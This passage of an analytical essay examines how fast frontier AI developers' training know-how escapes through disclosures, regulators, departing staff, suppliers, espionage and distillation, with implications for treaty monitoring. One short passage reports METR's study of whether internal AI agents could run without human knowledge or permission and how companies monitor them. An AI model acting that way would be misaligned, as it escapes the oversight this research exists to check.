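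Tacit knowledge probably matters more when the leak is partial. A few hours of copied network traffic might reveal the batch size and some of the training data, but not why the developer chose them or which alternatives failed. An engineer who had worked on the run could explain both in an afternoon, while a rival with only the traffic would have to work them out.

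## What do developers and regulators publish, and what do they withhold?

Developers know better than outsiders which of their secrets would help a rival, and their decisions about what to publish reveal some of that knowledge. But a company may also hide a fact because it is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit, or publish one to attract customers or staff. The most useful cases are therefore those in which secrecy or openness had a downside for the company.

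### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it studied, which also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

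Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers had to take METR's word for much of the result, which partly defeated the purpose of inviting an outsider. METR could still publish a table of the types of evidence it saw but could not describe. The last three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of that table, and the others are findings METR was free to publish.

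| Evidence | What METR could publish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| Growth in training compute | Faster growth did not cause the speed-up |
| Staff opinions | In informal polls, staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work |
| Key intermediate measures | Withheld |
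| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Withheld |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Withheld |

None of the withheld items is a training recipe, but a number that contains no know-how can still be sensitive if it shows how good a developer's know-how is. An estimate of algorithmic progress would show how fast Anthropic's methods are improving without explaining them, and a forecast would show when to expect a stronger model. Both are mainly useful for assessing Anthropic. A list of bottlenecks could also help a rival copy Anthropic's work, because it would show which problems Anthropic had solved and which were still holding it back.

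Anthropic let METR say that training compute was not the cause, but did not let it say how much the methods had improved. This is only limited evidence that Anthropic values secrecy about its methods more than secrecy about its compute, because METR published only a conclusion about compute, not the figures behind it.

METR reports that the company justified the redactions by saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

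Some of what Anthropic withheld in the summer of 2026 would not have helped another laboratory much. In its public risk report that August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

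The difference between "below two" and "about two" would be almost useless to an engineer at a rival company, but it would matter a great deal to the public and regulators. Anthropic may have simplified the statement innocently, but the example shows that a document can be confidential for several reasons at once, and an outsider who sees only the redacted version can't tell them apart.

Anthropic was more open about how it divides its compute, and published figures in September 2026. Such figures show a company's priorities, which helps a rival assess the company but not copy its models. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety midway through METR's assessment. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so its assessment does not verify Anthropic's account of how it divides its compute.

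### An assessment where redactions mattered less

Earlier in the year, METR had studied four companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

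The difference probably comes from the research questions. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, so it needed to know what the agents could do and how well the companies monitored them. The later study examined why Anthropic's models were improving faster, which is hard to explain without discussing the methods that improved them. An inspector who checks whether a developer follows a rule may therefore need fewer of its secrets than one who wants to know how it got ahead.

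The four-company study was lenient toward the companies. Any of them could have left without announcement before approving the release of its information, so they had less reason to fight over individual passages. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It says that it needed good relations with the companies, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

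Counting redactions can also understate how much a company withholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic based the risk report largely on private evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey, and summarised the results instead of blacking out the details.

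### What a loss curve tells a rival

Two weeks after METR published its assessment, OpenAI disclosed the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that laboratories rarely share. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on common limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a measure for these limits. He admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

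Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Researchers show the model a text it has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each one. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reversing the logarithm shows how much probability each model typically gave to the correct token:

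exp(−0.99) ≈ 37 percent

exp(−0.91) ≈ 40 percent

exp(−0.76) ≈ 47 percent

A rival can learn OpenAI's pace from this series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second.

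The curve also supports the earlier evidence that OpenAI relied on post-training for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply starting with GPT-5.3. A competitor that had moved most of its researchers to reinforcement learning would learn from this that pretraining was worth another look. This hint, like the one OpenAI gave when it released o1, might save a capable laboratory months.

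The new trend is based on few models, so a rival should be careful with it. Some researchers suspect that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI says its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop but does not rule it out.

The curve does not show what OpenAI changed, because loss falls with more compute, better data or a better recipe. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. A rival that knew both the loss and the training compute for each model could calculate how fast OpenAI's efficiency was improving. The published loss would therefore make a leaked or declared compute figure more valuable, and a state should consider whether one figure is already public before disclosing the other.

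The test set comes from OpenAI's own code, so a developer that puts more code into its training data would probably lower its loss on this test more than its loss on other text.

### Why the two companies' losses do not compare

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and Kaplan described this as responding in kind. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test text and units, so the losses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.279) and GPT-4o (0.904) cannot be compared directly. Taken at face value, they would mean that Claude typically gave the right token a probability of 76 percent and GPT-4o 40 percent.

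Units alone can make a large difference. Suppose that OpenAI's tokens average four characters (an assumed figure). A loss of 0.904 per token is then 0.226 per character:

0.904 / 4 = 0.226

Now suppose that another developer's software cuts the same text into tokens of five characters. A model that predicts the text exactly as well would have a higher loss, because each token contains more to predict:

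0.226 × 5 = 1.13

The predictions are equally good in all three cases, but the loss is 0.226, 0.904 or 1.13. The same problem can affect comparisons between one company's models. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change.

A competitor could convert the losses to a common unit if it knew how each company's software divides text, but to compare results on the same test set it would have to run its own model on OpenAI's private code. The published curves therefore show a rival how fast each company is improving on its own earlier results, but not which company is ahead or how far behind the rival itself is. If developers adopted Pachocki's proposal for a shared measure, they would need a common test, which would make the losses much more useful for assessment.

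Loss doesn't capture post-training, but Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An intelligence analyst might value a developer's latest loss figure for the same reason, especially if the model is months from release.

The timing of the disclosures raises a doubt about the METR redactions. METR had seen Anthropic's pretraining metrics by October, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who said he had no private information, strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained the equivalent loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic withheld them on 5 November because they could help competitors, then published them 29 days later. The loss curve could hardly have lost its value for copying in that time, but OpenAI had published in the meantime. A company gives up less by disclosing what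 its main competitor has already disclosed, and it looks worse if it refuses.

### What open-weight developers leave out

Developers who release their weights tend to publish much more. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, gives the total parameter count (671 billion), the number active for each token (37 billion), the training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the cluster (2,048 H800 chips). It also explains how the developers divided tokens among the experts and how they trained with 8-bit numbers. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, was similarly open in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, which has no connection with the K2 Team's models. That model has about one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Anyone can work out the approximate training compute:

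DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer loses nothing by publishing some of this, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters, and users need a description of the architecture to run the model. But both companies also published methods they could have kept secret. Moonshot released the algorithm it used to keep training stable and outlined how it generated practice tasks that require a model to use software tools.

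Developers disclose least about their training data. DeepSeek wrote that it had increased the share of mathematics and programming and added more languages, but it gave no percentages and did not release the text. Moonshot explained how it used a model to rewrite good passages in different styles, and published a test of the method. A model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered about 29 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 24 percent for one trained ten times on the original. Moonshot did not release the text either, so a rival would know that rewriting helps but would have to decide which passages to rewrite.

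Even generous developers withhold their training data, probably partly because they fear lawsuits and partly because the know-how is valuable. Their secrecy alone therefore doesn't show that data is the most valuable secret. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies over the text they trained on, and a developer that lists its sources may be giving future plaintiffs evidence. This legal risk explains why a company would hide the names of books and websites. It explains less well why so few publish their filtering rules or the proportions of each kind of text, which they could describe without naming sources. The K2 Team similarly observed that open releases rarely include such procedures.

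The openness about methods is also hard to interpret. These developers have generally been somewhat behind the best closed models, so a leader would learn less from them than they would learn from the leader. Publishing also helps them recruit researchers, who like to put their names to their results, and attract customers, who are more likely to build on a model whose workings they can examine. Moonshot may have thought that its training algorithm was valuable but that the publicity was worth more.

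### Secrecy at closed companies

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the parameter count (175 billion), the number of training tokens (300 billion) and the share that came from each of five datasets. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company declined to give details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety.

That list mixes resources with know-how, so it does not show which items OpenAI thought most valuable. A company loses very little by leaving its parameter count out of a report, and it may do so even if the number would save a rival only a day's work. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the number is valuable. A state that refuses an inspection risks much more, because it endangers a treaty, and one would expect it to be able to name the facts it is protecting.

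In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, along with a stricter internal review. If methods improve sixfold a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much compute, so even a short embargo can be useful. The choice of a temporary delay suggests that Google expected many of its findings to lose most of their commercial value fairly quickly, although it was also a compromise with researchers who wanted to publish.

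Former employees told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad compared with others. Such results may be useless to anyone trying to build a model. A single review process can therefore protect both valuable methods and the company's reputation, and outsiders can't tell which of the two an unpublished paper was withheld to protect.

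### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation on them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to record this information.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request the items it needs from the completed form, and national authorities can get items through the AI Office. A request must state its legal basis and purpose. Companies that build products on the model receive a smaller set of items without an official request.

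| Item on the form | Regulators | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Name, release date, licence and permitted uses | Yes | Yes |
| Type of architecture, inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Total parameter count | To two significant figures | A range |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them | General description | No |
| Stages and methods of training | General description | No |
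| Kinds of data, their origin and how the developer processed them | General description | General description |
| Amount of training data | Yes | No |
| Training time and training compute | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | No |

National authorities see some of the numbers in less detail than the AI Office does. For example, the AI Office can get training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude.

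Under the access rules, companies building on the model learn something about the data but not the compute. This is probably because the rules follow what each reader needs, rather than because compute is the more valuable secret. A company that wants to use a model in a hospital has to know whether the training data suits that purpose, but it doesn't need to know how many operations the training took.

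The form also captures numbers much more completely than know-how. Regulators who learn that a run took 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations know almost everything there is to know about that item. A few hundred words on the stages of training tell them little about a pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. The AI Office can even work out something that the form does not request. With the K2 Team's figures for compute and tokens, the rule of thumb gives the number of active parameters:

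2.1 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 15.1 trillion) ≈ 23 billion

The energy figure is close to what a power meter would record over a whole run. In the earlier example, 100,000 busy chips drew an extra 66.7 megawatts from the grid, or about 144,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days. A developer that completes the form for such a run already has to measure or estimate this total, although officials could not tell from it when the run started, paused or ended.

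The completed form is not public, but the Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data so that copyright owners and others can protect their rights. For text collected from the web, the summary must list the largest tenth of domains by volume, though small companies can give a shorter list. This is one of the few ways a rival can learn about a closed developer's data for free. The rival could collect pages from the same websites, but it would still have to work out which pages to keep. Many open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but their developers must still publish the data summary.

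Developers' willingness to complete the form is limited evidence of how they would respond to a treaty. The law requires the documentation, and EU officials have a legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential. A rival government would have no such duty unless the treaty created one. Public objections to the Code were mostly about issues other than the form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form, and complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

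## How fast do these secrets escape through staff, suppliers and spies?

A developer chooses what it publishes but has much less control over what its engineers remember when they leave for a competitor. Suppliers, hackers and spies also learn things the developer meant to keep secret. These existing leaks are the baseline for judging how much more treaty monitoring would expose.

### How experts rank the routes

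For their study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The study lists 44 ways of stealing an insight and estimates which attackers could use each. The attackers range in capability from a hobbyist with a few days and $1,000 to a leading state that spends years and up to $1 billion on one operation, with the equivalent of a thousand experts.

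The participants ranked human sources as the top concern. Spies can use traditional methods, such as bribery, extortion, seduction, or training an agent to win a job at the target company. But the participants also worried about employees who reveal secrets by accident at a conference or over dinner. A skilled questioner can steer an ordinary technical conversation towards a secret, and a researcher used to open discussion may not notice.

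Former employees were one of the few routes the experts thought even the weakest attackers could use. Others included exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. These routes mostly rely on a defender's mistake, so they take little skill to use.

Six of the 44 routes were not in RAND's earlier study of how to protect model weights. They matter for know-how because a useful idea can fit on a screen or in a few sentences. One of the six is reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to see sensitive information in the offices of 46 companies. The testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment's sponsor, 3M, sells privacy filters for screens, and the offices were not AI laboratories, so the success rate at a frontier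 developer could be quite different.

The experts disagreed about side channels, which are physical by-products of computing such as radio emissions, sound and power draw. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielding against side channels was worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community thought it essential against a hostile state. Their disagreement is little help in judging a treaty's power meter, which would in effect read a side channel with the owner's permission. The meter would measure a whole building's supply, whereas the disputed measures included soundproofing and shielded rooms, which protect conversations and individual machines.

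Participants in the exercise gave yes-or-no judgements about what is possible, which the researchers combined into scores from 1 to 5. Nobody counted how many secrets had escaped by each route. Still, the exercise suggests that insiders are a weak point at many companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security and think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures in the first two, but protection against a dishonest employee starts at the third.

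### Staff who change employers

Researchers often move between the leading laboratories. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data supplier, and hired its chief executive to run a new laboratory. Over the next few weeks, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including some who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A few recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks.

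The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the main wave of hiring. Meta had plenty of chips and could ask its recruits anything the law allowed, yet it took most of a year to turn their experience into a competitive model. Some of that time was spent building a new team, and the recruits' general ability may have mattered more than anything they knew about OpenAI's methods.

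The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. These figures give a rough idea of how soon someone who knows a secret will leave. If people leave at a steady rate and independently of each other, the chance that at least one member of a group leaves within six months is

1 − r^(n/4)

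Here r is the share of employees who stay for two years, and n is the number of people who know the secret. The 4 appears because two years contain four six-month periods.

| People who know the secret | At 67 percent retention | At 80 percent retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 percent | 24 percent |
| 20 | 86 percent | 67 percent |
| 100 | Nearly 100 percent | Nearly 100 percent |

Many employees who leave an AI developer do not join a rival, and many who do will keep their former employer's secrets. Senior researchers with valuable shares may also stay longer than average. Still, if a hundred engineers need a method for their daily work, at least one person who knows it will almost certainly have left within six months.

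California law makes it easy for an engineer to go straight to a competitor. The state has refused to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed elsewhere. Its courts also won't stop someone from taking a job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. Confidentiality agreements are still valid, so the engineer may use general skills in the new job but not specific trade secrets. In practice, it is hard to separate a secret, such as knowing that an approach fails, from general good judgement.

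Elsewhere, companies can make departing staff wait before joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Much of what an engineer knew when they left will be out of date by the end of that wait.

### What the lawsuits show

Companies that cannot stop employees from leaving can still sue over secrets those employees take. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing number of such cases to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI technology. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk write in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* that companies typically accuse an employee of copying model-related secrets in the final days of the job, hiding the copying and immediately joining a competitor.

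The best-known case so far is xAI's suit against OpenAI. In September 2025, xAI claimed that several former employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI, including source code for its Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI revise it, then dismissed it permanently in June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

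The ruling was about OpenAI's responsibility, so it does not show whether any know-how moved between the companies. Lawsuits are also a poor way to count leaks. They tend to involve copied files, because copying leaves a record on the company's computers, whereas a researcher can remember that a certain data mixture failed without leaving any record.

### Travel limits in China

China has tried to keep some of its AI researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report described a published rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits covered.

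DeepSeek had published its method for training R1 only weeks earlier, so the restrictions make little sense as a way to protect it. They could protect the researchers' next plans and the practical judgement that a written description leaves out, and make it harder for foreign companies to recruit the researchers. If the reports are right, Chinese officials seem to agree with RAND's experts about where the valuable knowledge is.

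### Suppliers who see the data

Data-labelling companies learn some of their customers' most useful know-how. To produce training examples or grade a model's answers, their workers need instructions on what a good answer looks like. The instructions also show which abilities the developer is trying to improve, often months before it releases a model.

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had put some of this material in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages about projects for Google, Meta and xAI, some of them marked confidential. Scale turned off public sharing and said it would investigate. There was no evidence that a competitor had found the documents before the reporters did.

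Reuters reported that month that Google planned to cut ties with Scale after the Meta deal, although Google had expected to spend about $200 million there that year. Customers feared that Meta, as a part owner of Scale, would be able to see their research priorities. Moving that much work to other suppliers is expensive and disruptive, so Google's plan is better evidence of the information's value than a statement that it is confidential.

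In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor, another large supplier of training data, by tampering with LiteLLM, a free software tool that thousands of companies use. This was one of the routes RAND's experts had thought feasible for almost any attacker. Wired reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while it investigated, and that OpenAI was checking whether the breach had exposed its training data. The attackers seem to have been criminals who wanted money, but a laboratory or a government could still get the stolen data if they resell it.

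One supplier often works for several leading developers, so a breach at that supplier can expose all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about cloud companies, services that host code and messages, security tools that can read a company's software, and outside consultants. If a host state refuses a treaty meter in order to protect a developer's training methods, it should therefore be able to say how many private companies already have access to those methods.

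### What spies are known to have taken

Few cases of espionage against frontier developers have been publicly proven. The clearest in 2025 and 2026 was that of Linwei Ding. His convictions for stealing Google's infrastructure secrets stand, but a judge acquitted him of economic espionage. In 2023, an intruder came closer to training methods by breaking into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their technology. The New York Times revealed the breach a year later and reported that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that executives believed the person had no ties to a foreign government.

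Other recent incidents are still allegations. In one, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises New York Times coverage, reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer and have not established what he meant to do with them. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

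US officials also suspect an executive of the computing company Megaspeed, who had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of passing information to Beijing. China denies the allegation, and Huang has told Congress that he does not believe it. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board does not think the relationship compromised company secrets.

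Attempts to steal secrets seem more common than proven thefts. IANS describes a Google AI engineer who met a woman at a New York gym. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up. He grew suspicious when she suggested lunch near his hotel, and Google's security team later told him she was probably a spy. One member of that team estimated that suspected approaches had nearly doubled in a year. Some of the increase may come from better reporting by staff, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all warned their employees about such approaches in 2026.

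The small number of convictions is weak evidence that little has been stolen. British and American investigators took about four years to identify Klaus Fuchs as the source of the Soviet Union's bomb design, and needed decrypted Soviet messages to do it. A successful theft from an AI developer in 2026 might not become public until the 2030s.

Enforcement may also have weakened. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A government strike force against technology theft had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, but the Trump administration later disbanded it. Some executives complain that government help with counterintelligence is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech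 espionage*).

Companies have responded by hiring their own specialists. Ma reports figures from the data firm Revelio Labs for the number of people hired into counterintelligence roles each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 hires in 2026 would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a large training run, but the rapid increase in hiring suggests that Anthropic expects serious attempts to steal its secrets. Part of the increase may be because the whole company has grown quickly.

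### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also learn from a developer's finished product by training its own model on the product's answers, which is called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies acknowledged that developers also use distillation legitimately, but said these companies had disguised their requests to get around restrictions.

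China rejected the accusation. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry's response did not address any of the claims about particular companies.

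*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported a White House claim that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee replied in July that Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 15 July, which left only two weeks to train a frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the claim and noted that copyright does not protect a model's output.

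The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built most of Kimi K3 from Fable 5's answers. Those answers could still have made a smaller contribution, because two weeks can be enough for a late round of training, as it was for the K2 Team. The American agencies also listed 18 models that Moonshot had allegedly used, and most of the alleged copying could have involved older models.

Public evidence about scale comes mainly from the companies that say they are victims. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), the total would be

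3.4 million × 2,000 = 6.8 billion tokens

This is about 0.04 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, so it could not have replaced pretraining. But it could have been important in post-training, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach R1's style of reasoning to several smaller models.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and a resemblance between two models is weak evidence of distillation. A model may call itself Claude, for example, only because its developer collected web pages that contained Claude's answers. The accusations are plausible and detailed, but the public evidence does not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

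A rival can distil a strong model by training its own model on the strong model's answers, which gives it some of the benefit of the developer's methods without revealing them. For example, training on solutions to coding problems can make the rival's model better at coding, but does not show how the developer chose its data or built its training environments. This makes those methods less valuable to steal. No security measure inside the data centre can prevent distillation, because the developer sells the answers to the public.

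### How soon rivals learned in other industries

Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) remains one of the few attempts to measure the speed of leaks directly. Mansfield asked 100 American firms how long their rivals took to learn about new technology. Rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Information travelled through suppliers, customers, patents, staff who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, and examination of the finished product.

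The survey recorded managers' estimates, and a firm may not know when its rival learned something. AI secrets could also spread faster, since many of the leading laboratories are in or near San Francisco and their engineers change jobs often. But a training recipe is a process, and Mansfield found that new processes leaked more slowly than new products, because outsiders could not buy a process and take it apart.

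If AI secrets leaked at the speed Mansfield found, they would often leak too late to matter. If methods improve sixfold a year, a rival that learned each new method a year late would always be a factor of six behind.

A rival that learns how a product works also needs time and money to make it. In a separate 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitation took about 70 percent of the original developer's time and 65 percent of its spending. Those products included drugs, which need long tests even when the formula is public. Software is easier to copy, so imitators probably save more in AI, but Meta's nine months suggest that copying still takes time.

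### What espionage did for East Germany

Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) measures how stolen information affected East Germany's productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. The Stasi, East Germany's secret service, kept records of nearly 190,000 pieces of information that its informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson matched these to industries and compared them with changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany.

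Industries that received more stolen information caught up more, or fell behind less. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the average productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. The effect was strongest in industries already closer to the West German level. Most of it came from a fairly small number of high-quality items, so the number of stolen documents was a poor measure of the harm.

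This result fits the earlier calculation in which a rival somewhat behind the leaders gained most from a stolen recipe, but it is not a direct estimate for AI. East Germany could not buy much Western technology openly, while an AI developer anywhere can read thousands of papers and download strong models. Glitz and Meyersson also could not run an experiment, and the Stasi may have sent more spies after technologies that East German factories were ready to use. East Germany remained much less productive than West Germany despite twenty years of successful spying.

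Soviet nuclear espionage had a larger strategic effect. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Here too, espionage sped up the work, but the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without it.

Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb's design, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not American disinformation. The *Smyth Report* gave them a checklist of problems to solve, and spies filled in some of the details it left out. A harmless-looking disclosure can therefore be more useful to a rival that already has stolen information. If a rival had stolen a document describing a developer's 60-day run, a power reading that showed a run of that length would make the rest of the document more believable.

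### The gap between open and closed models

The most common measure of how fast AI know-how spreads is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The cybersecurity gap may be larger because developers concentrate on the popular tests used in general rankings, while hacking ability depends more on specialised training.

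These figures compare released models. The leading closed developers have stronger unreleased models, so their actual lead is probably longer. But the figures may also make Chinese methods look worse than they are, because a developer with fewer chips that is three months behind in ability may have methods that are just as good.

Two laboratories that never exchange information will stay three months apart if they work at the same speed and one started three months later. A three-month gap therefore does not show that secrets leak within three months. Even without leaks, the follower knows which goals are achievable, can read published work and can study the leader's product.

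Independent work on reasoning models can look very similar. Moonshot announced its k1.5 model on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and both companies had arrived at much the same method. Their engineers may have talked to each other, but they had also read the same research and seen OpenAI's announcement of o1, which could explain the resemblance without any leak.

Shared details that nobody had a good reason to choose would be much better evidence of a leak than speed. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design, which was more complicated than the simplest kind of bomb. For the higher levels of security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend planting different small false details in each copy of a document, so that a detail that turns up elsewhere shows which copy leaked. Someone who sees only two models' scores can't check for such details.

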